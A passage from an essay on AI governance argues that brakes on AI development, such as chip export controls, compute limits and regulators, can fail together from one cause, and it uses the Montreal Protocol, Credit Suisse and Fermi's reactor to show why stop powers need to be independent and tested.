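If the measures share a cause of failure, adding more of them cannot bring the risk below 25 percent. Removing that cause would reduce the risk more than adding a fourth measure.

Many proposed brakes on AI could also fail together from a single cause. The US Commerce Department runs the chip export controls and issued the order against Anthropic's models, and all three major bills in Congress would put their new regulator there too. An administration that wanted faster AI development could weaken all of these at once. Most compute limits, whichever agency enforced them, would also fail together if researchers found a way to train dangerous models on ordinary hardware.

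Measures would be more independent if they did not all rely on the same institutions and facts. For example, a country could combine chip limits with inspectors inside laboratories, who might notice a more efficient training method that made the limits useless. Dutch or Taiwanese controls could continue if Washington abandoned its own, although American pressure has shaped some of them. Companies could also give outside auditors a contractual right to stop certain work, and that right would not automatically end when the government changed.

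Extra control measures in one country cannot make up for leaving out a rival that can continue the race on its own. Two independent shutdown systems in one reactor cannot shut down the reactor next door. The Montreal Protocol succeeded because its rules came to cover nearly every country, and backup measures then made those rules harder to evade.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also insist that a power to stop must have been used, or at least tested in front of independent observers. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI regulator could test its own powers by ordering a short halt to one training run and checking whether every computer involved stopped. The test would be annoying and expensive, but it would reveal a faulty control while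 there was still time to repair it.

Negotiators had years to add to the Montreal Protocol after they saw how the first version worked. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward. An 18-month takeoff may leave no time to learn from a failed brake and build another. Governments could begin with one clear rule now, but they would need the others ready before the takeoff began, as Fermi's team had the cadmium solution ready before Weil pulled out the last rod.
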